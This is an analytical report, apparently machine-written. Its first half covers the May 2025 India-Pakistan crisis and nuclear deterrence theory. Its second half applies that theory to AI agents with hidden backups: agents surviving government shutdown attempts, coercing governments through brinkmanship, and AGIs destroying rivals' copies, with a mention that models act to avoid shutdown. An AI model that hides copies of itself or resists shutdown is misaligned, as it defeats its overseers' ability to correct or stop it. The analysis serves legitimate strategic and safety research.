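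India first suspended its part in the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers that Pakistan's farms depend on. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites, five in Pakistani-held Kashmir and four in Pakistani Punjab. Two of the Punjab targets, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were old centers of Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. India had not struck so deep into the province since 1971. India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan said the dead were civilians and eventually put their number at 40. Clary doubts the Indian figure because Pakistan had expected an attack for two weeks and had begun emptying likely targets.

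India attacked no Pakistani military bases that night and did not try to destroy Pakistan's air defenses first. In *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (India's name for the operation), Ladwig (2026) infers that India accepted more risk to its aircraft to signal restraint. Pakistani fighters and missile batteries were therefore fully ready and shot down several Indian aircraft. An Indian defense attaché later blamed the losses on political limits, but senior commanders have denied that politicians interfered.

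India and Pakistan still dispute how many aircraft each lost. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* lists four, a Rafale, a Mirage, a MiG-29 and a Sukhoi-30. Clary found evidence for up to four, and Ladwig considers only two well supported. India's top military officer admitted at the end of May that India had lost aircraft, but did not say how many and rejected Pakistan's figure. In August the head of the Indian Air Force claimed that India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

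On the next two nights Pakistan sent hundreds of drones across the border, aimed at 15 places on the first night by India's count. Many were cheap decoys, probably meant to make Indian radars switch on and reveal their positions. India replied each time by attacking Pakistani air-defense radars with its own drones, and announced that it was responding "in the same domain, with the same intensity". The signal largely failed because Pakistan publicly denied sending any drones. Pakistanis who believed their government saw an unprovoked attack on Lahore and Karachi, their two largest cities. Those who did not believe it could still think that striking these cities was an excessive response to drones over smaller Indian towns.

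The largest attacks came early on 10 May. India fired cruise missiles and other long-range weapons at at least eleven military sites, including Nur Khan air base, beside Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. Later that morning it cratered a runway at Sargodha and hit aircraft hangars at other bases. The strikes did visible damage, but not enough to put the bases out of action. Pakistan launched larger drones and short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases. India admitted limited damage at four of them, and satellite photographs have shown little damage. That afternoon the two armies agreed to stop firing.

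On 8 May, U.S. Vice President J. D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business." The next day, however, he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi after receiving intelligence that alarmed American officials, who have not said what it was. Pakistan thanked the United States for arranging the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had agreed to it directly.

Fewer than 200 people died in the May 2025 crisis, according to Clary, perhaps most of them in shelling along the Line of Control, where soldiers on both sides fired on nearby villages. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) calls the crisis the most severe confrontation since 1971, and Kimball and Liang's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (2025) calls it the worst direct violence since 1999. Kargil killed at least five times as many people, but all the fighting took place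 in one stretch of mountains, while the weapons used in 2025 reached much farther.

### The limits both sides kept in 2025

Neither country sent pilots into the other's airspace or tried to take ground, and their navies did not fight. Both kept to their 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they made fewer public nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistani officials said that the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, would meet, but the defense minister then denied that any meeting was planned.

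Pakistan also apparently held back its Babur cruise missile. Its military said that it had fired the Fatah-I and Fatah-II, short-range weapons with conventional warheads, but there is no public evidence that it fired the Babur. That missile can fly several hundred kilometers and would have put many more Indian bases within reach. It can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the army command that operates it also handles nuclear missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that a government under attack from a dual-capable missile has no reliable way to tell which warhead is coming. If Pakistan did hold the Babur back, Indian radar crews never had to guess which warhead one was carrying. Pakistan may also have been saving a limited stock for a longer war, so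 the choice is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said in July 2025 that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile flying toward Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He may have exaggerated the figure for effect, but Pakistan's crews did have to guess what the missile carried.

India took more risk in choosing its targets. Kristensen and Korda report that Indian strikes hit air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. The staff that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations has offices a little over a kilometer from the Nur Khan base. Ladwig cites satellite evidence that India also struck the entrance to an underground complex near Sargodha, in an area reputed to hold part of the nuclear stockpile. The Indian Air Force denied attacking the storage site there, and Ladwig found no evidence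 that India aimed at nuclear weapons. A Pakistani commander without satellite photographs might not have been able to tell at the time whether India was aiming at them.

Ladwig explains India's conduct as "bounded punishment", a short series of precise strikes that does visible harm while limiting targets and duration. He does not claim it will deter future attacks. BASIC puts more weight on "mutual confidence", each side's trust that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. In May 2025 both governments could tell their citizens they had won, which made it easier to stop fighting.

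### India's replies have grown

| Crisis | What set it off | India's military reply | Limit India kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seized heights in Indian-held Kashmir | Ground and air offensive | Stayed on its side of the Line of Control |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked parliament, then an army camp | Sent about 500,000 troops to the border | Did not attack |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Gunmen killed 166 people | None | Did not attack |
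| 2016 | Gunmen killed 19 soldiers at Uri | One night of commando raids | Stayed close to the Line of Control |
| Balakot, 2019 | A bomber killed 40 police at Pulwama | One air strike in undisputed Pakistan | Avoided military targets |
| May 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam | Four days of missile and drone strikes, including on air bases | Sent no army or pilots into Pakistan |

The size of India's military replies has had little relation to the number of people killed in the attacks. The Mumbai attack killed six times as many people as Pahalgam, but India did not reply with force. Between the two attacks, India acquired better drones and missiles, and its voters came to expect retaliation after Modi took office in 2014. Indian leaders also saw Pakistan tolerate each reply without nuclear escalation.

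### The dispute over what nuclear weapons did

Ganguly argued in 2008 that nuclear weapons had reduced the risk of full-scale war in South Asia, and that fear of them was critical in keeping the crises of 1999 and 2001–02 from escalating. Events since then fit this claim. India and Pakistan have had four more crises, including one in which missiles landed near Rawalpindi, and none has become a war like those of 1965 or 1971.

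However, Ganguly observes that the wars before 1998 were limited too, with the possible exception of 1971. Neither army had much firepower, commanders on both sides had trained in the British tradition and could predict each other's moves, and senior officers kept to informal agreements to avoid excessive force. If the two countries usually fought limited wars without nuclear weapons, the limited wars since 1998 are less surprising, which weakens the inference.

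Kapur and Ganguly agree that nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan to support the revolt in Kashmir, and Ganguly and his coauthor Devin Hagerty wrote that Pakistan would probably not have tried Kargil without them. Kapur and Ganguly disagree about whether the weapons then restrained India. Ganguly thinks they did, which would mean that the weapons both caused the small conflicts and contained them, as the paradox predicts. Kapur credits diplomacy and the weaknesses of the Indian army with ending the first two crises, so he thinks luck played a large part in containing them and cannot be relied on.

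Cohen expects fear to make South Asian leaders more cautious, as it did the superpowers' leaders. On this reasoning, Pakistan became more careful after the 2002 crisis frightened Musharraf, as the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Khrushchev.

Krepon hoped for the same kind of learning but was less sure of it. His paper *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, written around 2004, divides the paradox into two claims. The first is that nuclear weapons increase tension between rivals, which he thought South Asia had already amply demonstrated. The second is that the rivals will nonetheless avoid a major war. He thought nobody could yet say with confidence whether this was true, but that the answer might become clearer once both India and Pakistan felt completely assured of a secure second strike. He counted himself a pessimist but took some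 encouragement from talks in June 2004, at which the two governments agreed to improve their hotlines and work toward giving notice of missile tests.

The years after 2002 partly support Cohen. A ceasefire took hold along the Line of Control in 2003. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict fell from several thousand a year around 2001 to a few hundred or fewer a decade later. Pakistan has not sent regular troops to seize Indian-held territory since Kargil. But the crises did not fade as they did in Europe after the agreements of the early 1970s. India and Pakistan have settled nothing about Kashmir, and their formal talks broke off after the Mumbai attacks and never fully recovered.

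The two sides can also learn opposite lessons from frightening crises. Musharraf may have learned in 2002 that provoking India was dangerous. Indian leaders learned in 2016 and 2019 that a limited strike on Pakistan did not start a nuclear war. In late May 2025, India's top military officer said that there was a lot of space between conventional operations and the nuclear threshold. Leaders who believe this will use some of that space. The South Asian Voices (2025) account of the 2025 crisis says that both governments now expect their crises to stay below the nuclear level.

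### Kapur's account after India began to strike back

Kapur based his 2005 argument on the years 1999 to 2002, when Pakistan acted boldly and India held back. Since then, India has struck Pakistan three times, with more force each time. If the nuclear shield he described was meant to prevent any Indian strike, it has failed.

Pakistan's nuclear weapons protect it from fewer kinds of Indian reply than they did in 2002. Pakistan can still expect them to deter an invasion, because India has not attempted a full conventional offensive, the reply Pakistan feared most, since the 1998 tests. But it can no longer expect them to deter limited retaliation. India found replies that did less harm and carried less nuclear risk, such as commando raids and precision missiles, and for these the risk no longer outweighed the gain.

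In 2025, moreover, India itself behaved as the red-line mechanism predicts a stronger side will, though militants based in Pakistan may still have relied on the shield in the weeks before. The two mechanisms can operate one after the other in the same crisis, so Kapur's choice between them was too sharp. He did foresee the direction of change, warning by 2008 that Pakistan's attacks had pushed India toward a more aggressive conventional doctrine that could make future crises escalate quickly.

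The decline in violence is harder for Kapur to explain. According to Ganguly, Kapur argues that Pakistan became more willing to provoke India as its arsenal grew. Yet between 2002 and 2012 Pakistan's stockpile roughly doubled while deaths in Kashmir fell steeply. Kapur attributes the calmer years after 2002 to American pressure on Pakistan over terrorism and to the revolt the Pakistani army soon faced near the Afghan border. This explanation is plausible, but if such pressures can outweigh the nuclear shield for a decade, the shield is only one of several influences on Pakistani policy.

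The decline does not support India's new policy either, because most of it happened while India was not striking back. Indian officials believe that the raids and air strikes deter attacks, but the Pulwama attack came after India's 2016 raids, and the Pahalgam attack came after its 2019 air strikes. If the militant groups act partly on their own, punishing the Pakistani state may have little effect on them. It may even reward them if they want a war between the two countries.

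### Pakistan's rocket force

The fighting in May exposed a weakness in full-spectrum deterrence. Pakistan had the Nasr to use against an invasion and larger nuclear missiles in case of a catastrophe, but it had little to answer conventional missile strikes on its air bases except short-range Fatahs, most of which missed or were intercepted. Using the Babur would have brought the nuclear command into a conventional exchange.

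In August 2025 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced a new Army Rocket Force Command to operate conventional missiles. The next month Pakistan tested the Fatah-4, a cruise missile with a stated range of 750 kilometers. If the rocket force fires only conventional weapons and India knows it, India would be less likely to mistake an incoming missile for a nuclear one. Pakistan could also answer a conventional strike in kind instead of having to choose between accepting it and threatening nuclear war.

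The same change makes a longer exchange possible. In May, Pakistan's lack of usable long-range missiles helped keep the fighting short. In the 1960s, West European governments worried that stronger NATO conventional defenses would make a longer war possible, and the worry is greater here because India's and Pakistan's main cities are close to the border. A rocket force also strengthens deterrence by increasing the damage India can expect in return for its strikes. Which effect is larger depends on how far India trusts that the two missile forces are separate, which no outsider can verify.

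### Indian warheads at sea

Krepon's condition, that both sides feel assured of a secure second strike, has come closer to being met on the Indian side. India long kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 it "may have started to deploy" a few warheads on one submarine making occasional patrols. According to Outlook Business (2026), SIPRI counted 12 of India's roughly 190 warheads as deployed and 178 as stored. India's World notes that the claim of deployment is based on one carefully worded sentence. The claim is inferred from India's patrols and its practice of sealing missiles in canisters, and India's government has not confirmed it.

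Pakistan had about 170 warheads. Its land-based missiles and aircraft are well established, but it is still developing and testing weapons for use at sea. Its force might still survive an attack. Even if India could destroy 95 percent of the warheads, eight or nine would remain, enough to kill millions of people. But Pakistani planners have to consider several Indian programs together. India is putting multiple warheads on its Agni-V missile, it is building missile defenses, and in May 2025 it showed that it could hit Pakistani bases accurately with conventional weapons. In 2008, Ganguly expected deterrence to stay robust unless India acquired effective missile defenses.

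Pakistani officials now argue that India is preparing to strike first. Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to the National Command Authority, said in London that India's patrols pointed toward "an offensive first-strike posture", according to Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026). Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026) reports that Kidwai, now an adviser to the same body, questioned India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and said that Pakistan might review how it deploys its own weapons.

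The submarine is weak evidence for this charge, because it reduces India's need to fire early, as Polaris did for the United States. Multiple warheads and missile defenses are more worrying, since they could help an attacker destroy most of a small arsenal and intercept the rest. Pakistan could respond by keeping some of its warheads mounted and ready, which would make them safer from a first strike but increase the risk of accidents and misjudgment.

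Krepon's test is therefore still unresolved. Snyder's argument assumes mutual security, which India and Pakistan have only in part. India is more secure than it was in 1999, and Pakistan is perhaps less sure of its own arsenal than before May 2025. If Pakistan's insecurity grows, Snyder's logic predicts fewer conventional attacks, and Kapur's predicts that India will be more reluctant to retaliate heavily. Both predictions depend on Indian leaders believing the danger is real, and their public statements suggest they do not.

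### Since the ceasefire

Two days after the fighting stopped, Modi said that India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms and would not give in to nuclear blackmail. The first test came on 10 November 2025, when a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. The government called it a terrorist attack, and investigators linked the suspects to Jaish-e-Mohammed, but India did not strike Pakistan. Its leaders evidently kept the freedom to decide case by case, as governments that announce firm rules often do.

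Both governments have continued to threaten force. In October 2026 India's defense minister, Rajnath Singh, said India would respond to another attack from across the border more powerfully than it had before, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan issues Blunt Warning to New Delhi* (2026), a strongly partisan report. Pakistan's foreign ministry promised a forceful response. If both governments mean what they say, the next crisis would start at about the level where the last one ended, leaving less time for foreign governments to intervene and fewer steps of escalation before an attack on nuclear forces.

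Pakistani writers discussed that prospect in November. *Can Full Spectrum Deterrence Keep Up The Strategic Equilibrium In South Asia?* (The Friday Times, 2026) applies the stability-instability paradox to the region. In *War is not an option* (Geo News, 21 November 2026), Munir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador to the United Nations, warned that India was creating conditions that could trigger another conflict.

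## What a secure backup protects and what it leaves exposed

India and Pakistan can hide some of their warheads but not their cities. The same was true of the superpowers, and Snyder's argument assumes that each side's population is exposed. An AI agent with a secure backup is also hard to destroy completely, but it may have much less to lose.

Snyder and Kapur wrote about states with missiles. This report extends their arguments to backups using its own reasoning, except where it names a source for the point. The numbers are invented.

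### What an attack can take from an agent

The claim that nobody can disarm an agent may mean that the agent will continue to exist, that it can still hurt its attacker, or that attackers can't reach the things it values, which could include computing power, money, unfinished work, its reputation, and the people or other agents it relies on. A stored copy protects only the agent's existence, whereas a missile submarine protects a country's ability to retaliate but not its cities.

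The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes survival from retaliation. It lists abilities that would let an AI system keep operating while people tried to shut it down, including copying its code and weights to new hardware and, separately, offensive capabilities that could stop others from regaining control. A system could have one of these abilities without the other.

Running a stored copy takes far less hardware than creating the agent did. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments will still be able to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that an advanced model might need 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips for training but only a few to run. However, a restored agent may be running and still be unable to retaliate. Its passwords may no longer work, a bank may have frozen its money, and its opponent may now control the machines it would have used to strike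 back.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that whatever an AI agent's goal, it needs money, energy and above all computing power, without which it cannot run. The paper therefore proposes that the law create a kind of corporation that AI agents would manage and that would own their assets, so that a court could take damages from it. The agents would then have a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. A rival could use the same dependence on resources to deter an agent, by threatening assets that a backup does not cover.

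A restored agent can also lose whatever it has learned or done since its last backup. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who pays for a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and the Shriya restored a week later remembers nothing of the last five months. She has to retake her knitting course. She has also forgotten a promise to give lectures in China, and Schwitzgebel doubts that it fully binds her. She would lose much more if the backup were ten years old, so he suggests that death might become a matter of degree.

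An agent restored from a copy made before a crisis will not remember which limits its rival announced or what the two sides agreed. It may break an agreement without knowing it exists, which is a new route to inadvertent escalation.

The economist Robin Hanson draws a similar distinction in *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of simulated human minds. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he says that erasing every copy of a trained mind might be a great loss, while erasing a copy made a few hours earlier would usually be a small one. This assumes that the copies are interchangeable, and they may not be. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the agent is the model, a single running instance, or a group of instances working together. The AI company Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models sometimes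 act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this policy will not work as intended if each instance has its own goals. A backup makes an agent less afraid of destruction only if the agent expects the restored copy to pursue the same goals and cares about nothing else that the attack would erase.

### Three cases

How far the nuclear comparison holds depends on which of these protections each side has.

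| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a secure backup | Both agents | One agent | Both agents |
| Who could retaliate after an attack | Both | Only its opponent | Either, but with nothing worth hitting |
| Exposed assets that matter | Both have them | Both have them | Neither has them |
| What discourages an all-out attack | Fear of retaliation | Difficulty of finishing the job | Nothing |

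**Case A.** Suppose two agents run large competing businesses. Each has a hidden copy, data centers that the other could wreck, and a second set of machines from which it could strike back if it lost those data centers. Neither would gain from an all-out attack, since it would lose its own data centers in return. Either might still steal the other's customer records or slow down its service. These agents are in the same position as nuclear rivals, and Snyder's argument applies to them for the same reasons it applies to states.

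The backups add little to deterrence in Case A. If both agents deleted their stored copies but kept the second set of machines, each would still fear the other's retaliation. A copy adds to deterrence only if the agent could restore it in time, with enough access and equipment to do damage.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterrence between states, also relies on exposed assets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain a monopoly on advanced AI would have to expect rivals to sabotage the project before it was complete. Rivals could also threaten assets unrelated to AI. The threat of sabotage works because data centers are large, slow to build and hard to hide. Stored weights are none of these things, so MAIM would not deter an agent that cared only about keeping its weights.

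*Lessons from the Cold War*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that dependence on people could restrain AI. AI systems rely on data centers and power grids that people run, so a system that destroyed human society would eventually stop working. The essay recommends preserving this dependence for as long as possible. It also mentions evidence that mutual assured destruction encouraged risky behavior in smaller conflicts, but does not discuss whether shared dependence would do the same. By Snyder's reasoning it might, because an AI system deterred from destroying society could still gain from smaller attacks.

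Case A may be hard to reach, because an agent's means of retaliation could be much easier to destroy than its backup. If both agents keep their means of attack on servers that the other has located, each does better by striking first, as in Wohlstetter's gun duel. The loser could be restored from a hidden copy, but without its means of attack, so hidden copies would not give the pair crisis stability.

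Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give another reason to strike first. Killing a country's population destroys its economy, but an attacker that hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and take over its production. The attacker gains if it succeeds, whereas a nuclear first strike at best prevents a loss. They add that stability would decline if cyberattacks became harder to trace. An agent that does not know who attacked it cannot retaliate with confidence, so a rival that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation.

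In **Case B**, one agent has a secure backup but no way to strike back, and its opponent has both weapons and assets. The opponent might be a government that wants to shut the agent down. The opponent does not have to fear retaliation, so Snyder's reason for restraint at the highest level of conflict does not apply.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a formula that helps to separate the effect of hiding from the effect of retaliation. The 2025 paper uses it to contrast nuclear rivals with companies or states racing to build advanced AI. Let V be the value of eliminating the opponent, π the probability that a first strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking first pays when V is larger than

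(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose that the attempt costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success. Against a submarine force that would do damage of 1,000 if the attempt failed, the prize has to be worth more than (1 + 900) / 0.1, or 9,010. Against a hidden copy that cannot retaliate, the prize only has to be worth more than 1 / 0.1, or 10. If the chance of success fell to zero, no prize would be large enough in either case. A backup can therefore deter an attempt at elimination only if it is very well hidden, whereas a submarine force deters even an attacker with a fair chance of finding it.

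A hidden copy works through deterrence by denial. Federal News Network's *The new cyber deterrent isn't a weapon, it's cyber recovery* (2026), an opinion article about American military networks, recommends this approach. It argues that threats of punishment will not be enough once AI agents launch attacks, and that an adversary who doubts that a cyberattack will succeed is less likely to follow it with a physical one. The argument applies best to an attacker that wants to put a system out of action, and less well to a thief, who succeeds by copying the data even if the victim restores everything.

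The formula also treats an attack as successful only if it eliminates the agent. An opponent that wants the agent's machines, or a month without its interference, can succeed even if a copy survives. It can also attack again each time the agent returns. The agent loses money and equipment every time, while the opponent loses only what it spends on the attack.

An opponent may not need to find the copies if it can control the computers that could run them. Barnett considers this substantially harder than controlling training, since an agent can run on a few chips and small groups of chips are easy to overlook. If an agent could also acquire computers and spread without human help, governments might have to consider extreme measures. Barnett cites a RAND study that examined shutting down the global internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground.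 Even these might fail, for example because some data centers are shielded. A government could therefore take away most of the agent's influence without ever being sure that it had destroyed every copy.

**Case C.** Both agents have secure backups, and neither has anything else important that the other could damage, so it makes little difference whether they have weapons. An all-out attack would do the victim almost no harm, so the threat of one restrains neither agent.

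The stability-instability paradox does not apply here, because Snyder's argument assumes a strong deterrent at the highest level of conflict and these agents have none. They also have no reason to keep a conflict limited. Each will do whatever brings it some gain, and a conflict may look limited only because neither side finds doing more worth the effort.

Threatening individual copies would not restore deterrence. Bostrom and Shulman note that some groups of digital minds might not care about casualties as long as the group could recover, and that legal penalties might have to target the group's goals instead. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins who are each content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing one twin does not deter the other, and the innocent one may even confess to protect her sister. Copies of an agent with a shared goal could behave the same way.

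Pure examples of Case C should be rare if Arbel and colleagues are right that every long-term goal requires resources. An agent with a deadline can also miss it even if a perfect copy of the agent starts up a week later. Some agents could still come close to Case C. For example, an instance that works for an hour on a minor task, using weights its owner has stored in many places, has almost nothing an opponent could threaten.

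### How a backup changes the two calculations

In the earlier calculation, an attacker goes ahead if the probability of all-out conflict, p, is below G / (G + L), where G is its gain and L is its loss in all-out conflict. Snyder argued that secure arsenals make limited attacks attractive by lowering p, whereas a backup does so by lowering L.

Suppose G is 10 and L is 1,000, as before, and 960 of the loss comes from the agent's own destruction and 40 from its other assets. A secure backup removes the 960, so the highest risk the agent will accept rises from about 1 percent to 10 / (10 + 40), or 20 percent.

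The effect of a backup depends on how much of the loss is the agent's own existence. If its existence accounted for only 100 of the 1,000 and its assets for 900, a backup would raise the limit only from 0.99 to 1.1 percent. An agent with a large business, or close ties to people it cares about, would be nearly as cautious with a backup as without one.

The defender's limit is B / N, the gain from a heavy reply divided by the loss from all-out conflict. If B is 50, a secure backup that cuts N from 5,000 to 100 raises the limit from 1 percent to 50 percent.

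| What all-out conflict could still destroy | Attacker's loss (L) | Highest risk the attacker accepts | Defender's loss (N) | Highest risk the defender accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and all assets (no backup) | 1,000 | 1% | 5,000 | 1% |
| Many assets (backup) | 200 | 4.8% | 1,000 | 5% |
| Few assets (backup) | 40 | 20% | 100 | 50% |
| Nothing (backup) | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The defender's higher limit removes Kapur's shield. In the earlier example, the defender held back because a full reply carried a 1.2 percent risk of all-out conflict, which made the attack worth 7.5 to the weaker side. A defender with a backup would reply, and the attack would be worth about −260. An attacking agent could no longer rely on the danger of escalation, as Pakistan did, to deter the defender from replying.

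Snyder's mechanism and a backup can both produce more limited attacks, but they affect all-out conflict differently. If a nuclear power makes ten limited attacks, each with a 0.5 percent chance of becoming an all-out war, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent. An agent with L at 40 would find an attack worthwhile even at a 15 percent risk, since the expected gain of 8.5 exceeds the expected loss of 6. Ten attacks at that risk would have about an 80 percent chance of leading to all-out conflict at least once. Low-level conflict would be more frequent, without the stability at the top that is supposed to make up for it. The calculation leaves out damage to bystanders who have no backups.

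A backup more closely resembles a missile defense or an effective bomb shelter, which reduces what a country would lose in a nuclear war. American strategists worried that a country that could protect its cities might become willing to start a war. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed each of them only two missile-defense sites, so most of their cities stayed exposed. A treaty limiting an agent's backups would follow the same logic, but nobody could check whether the agent had kept another copy.

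When both sides have backups, the effects may partly cancel out. The probability p in the attacker's calculation depends on how readily the opponent would escalate, and an opponent with its own backup has less to fear from escalating. If this raised p from 15 to 30 percent, the attack in the example would be worth 7 − 12, or −5, and the agent would hold back. The net effect is unclear without knowing how much a backup increases the opponent's willingness to escalate.

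The effect is clearest when only one side has a backup and both can do harm. Suppose an agent with an N of 100 confronts a government whose N is 5,000 because its citizens would die. With 50 at stake for each, the agent would accept a 50 percent risk of disaster and the government only 1 percent. In Powell's account of brinkmanship, the agent is much more resolute, so the government should give way early. This danger does not arise in Case B because the agent there has no means of creating the shared risk.

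### Copies that someone may already have found

The calculations assume that both sides know whether the backup is secure, but the history of missile submarines suggests that they may not. According to *Intelligence* (2001), from the military news site StrategyPage, an American submarine followed a Soviet missile submarine undetected for fifty days in 1978 and could have destroyed it at any time. The Soviet navy reportedly learned of this ability from spies in the 1980s and was shocked.

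Historians still debate how much the Soviet government knew about American tracking of its submarines. In one account in *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, American strategy depended partly on the Soviets never realizing how often American boats followed theirs. But the Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from official US statements since 1970 that Soviet missile submarines were targets. Both could be right, since the Soviets may have known that the Americans were trying to follow their submarines but not how often they succeeded. Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles was much better than scholars had assumed, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts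 admit.

An agent could make the same mistake about its backup. Suppose it believes L is 40, but its opponent has secretly located every copy, so L is really 1,000. The agent will accept a 15 percent risk of all-out conflict because it expects the attack to be worth +2.5, when the true value is 8.5 − 150, or −141.5. The opponent has little reason to correct it, because revealing that it had found the copies would prompt the agent to make new ones. Deterrence then fails even though the opponent can do enough damage to deter an agent that knew its copies had been found.

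A file is also harder to check on than a submarine. An opponent can read a stored copy without changing it, so a fingerprint check that detects tampering will not detect the theft. Each time the agent contacts a copy to see whether it is intact, the message may help an opponent locate it. But the agent may not learn that the drive holding a copy has failed if it never contacts that copy.

Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it to find weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. Making more backups reduces the chance of losing them all but increases the chance that an opponent steals one and learns how to attack the rest.

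Rivals face the opposite uncertainty, because they may doubt that a backup exists. In 1960, the United States could prove that it had missile submarines by launching a missile from one, without disclosing where the boats would patrol. An agent can prove that it has a hidden copy by producing it, but the copy is then no longer hidden. The agent might keep another, but rivals would have to take that one on trust too. Returning after an attack would be the most convincing proof, but by then the backup has failed to deter that attack.

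Rivals may assume that copies exist. Barnett explains that training already spreads many copies of a model across many chips, that developers save numerous versions along the way, and that the weights of the leading openly released models take up only about one terabyte. A developer that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to another government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. An agent without a backup may therefore benefit from its rivals' suspicion that it has one. But an agent that wanted to reassure its rivals by giving up its copies could not prove that it had done so.

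It is uncertain whether hiding will become easier or harder. Stefanick (2025) expects measures that protect missile submarines to improve faster than threats to them and to keep the submarines reliable for at least twenty years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, warns that AI might make it much easier for intelligence agencies to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. Files are in some ways easier to hide than submarines, since a drive can sit unpowered in a drawer, making no noise and sending no messages. But somebody has to put it there and somebody or something has to retrieve it, so an opponent may do better to look for those people and their records than for the drive.

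### An essay on war between AIs

A 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the pen name A. Nobody, discusses backups in a war between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. The author predicts that the first AGI able to eliminate its rivals will do so in a single surprise attack, and that researchers will see only an advanced system failing for no apparent reason. The author describes the essay as speculation and offers no evidence that such a war has taken place.

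The author treats hidden backups as the main obstacle. A very capable system would not depend on a single machine, so an attacker would have to destroy every running instance and every copy from which the target could be restored. The author argues that the attacker would wait until it could reach them all. It would first map the target's processors, offline servers and ways of copying itself, and predict where hidden copies were likely to be. To reach drives with no network connection, it might use hacked robots, drones or people who did not know what they were helping to do. If it could not confirm that it had found everything, it might delay the attack.

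Waiting solves the problem only if the attacker can eventually be certain that it has found every copy. Suppose the target has twenty copies and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of having located each one. The chance that it has found all twenty is only about 82 percent. The attacker also does not know how many copies exist, and the target can make more while the attacker waits. An attacker that insisted on certainty might never attack, in which case the backups would have worked as deterrence by denial.

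Waiting carries other risks. An attacker has to break into systems to learn where a target keeps its copies, and the target may notice. Destroying drives in several buildings on the same day would be hard to pass off as a software fault, which conflicts with the essay's prediction that nobody would realize a war had happened. A weaker system that suspected a perfect attack was coming would also have reason to attack first, however imperfectly, to disrupt the preparations.

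An attacker may also decide that it does not need to destroy every copy. If it destroys all the running instances and takes over their hardware, the target has to find new computers, load a backup and recover access to its accounts. The attacker can use that time to strengthen its position. If it can also suppress each surviving copy as it appears, those copies matter much less to it.

Later in the essay, the author concedes that permanent destruction is hard to guarantee, since encrypted copies might lie dormant where nobody could detect them. The winner would then have to keep watching for its rival's return. The author expects the winner to prevail eventually, because it would be gaining resources and experience while the loser spent most of its intelligence on staying hidden. This is Case B, in which the survivor still exists but has lost nearly everything it could have used to threaten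 anyone. The author does not consider the possibility that the loser kept a secure means of retaliation, which the winner would have had to weigh before the first attack.

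## Whether agents with backups would probe, coerce and fight more

Snyder's argument is most likely to apply to two agents that each have a hidden copy, assets the other could damage, and a protected means of hitting back (Case A in the previous section). The argument that such agents would fight more small conflicts depends on six premises.

1. Each agent knows that neither can eliminate the other.
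2. They have a dispute that is worth a small fight.
3. A threat to answer a small attack with all-out conflict is not credible.
4. The victim has no adequate small reply.
5. Both agents recognize the same limits and keep to them.
6. The attacker expects no lasting cost.

If all six premises are true, a small attack benefits the attacker. The premises about survival, disputes, all-out replies and limits come from Snyder's argument and its critics. The premise about small replies comes from research on cyber conflict, and the one about lasting losses comes from the theory of repeated games. None of the writers below proposed this combination, and the numbers are invented unless they come from a source.

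### Knowing that neither can finish the other

An agent has good reason to believe that its rival would survive an attack. Copies are easy to make, and a developer cannot prove that it has deleted one, so a careful agent will assume that a copy of its rival exists.

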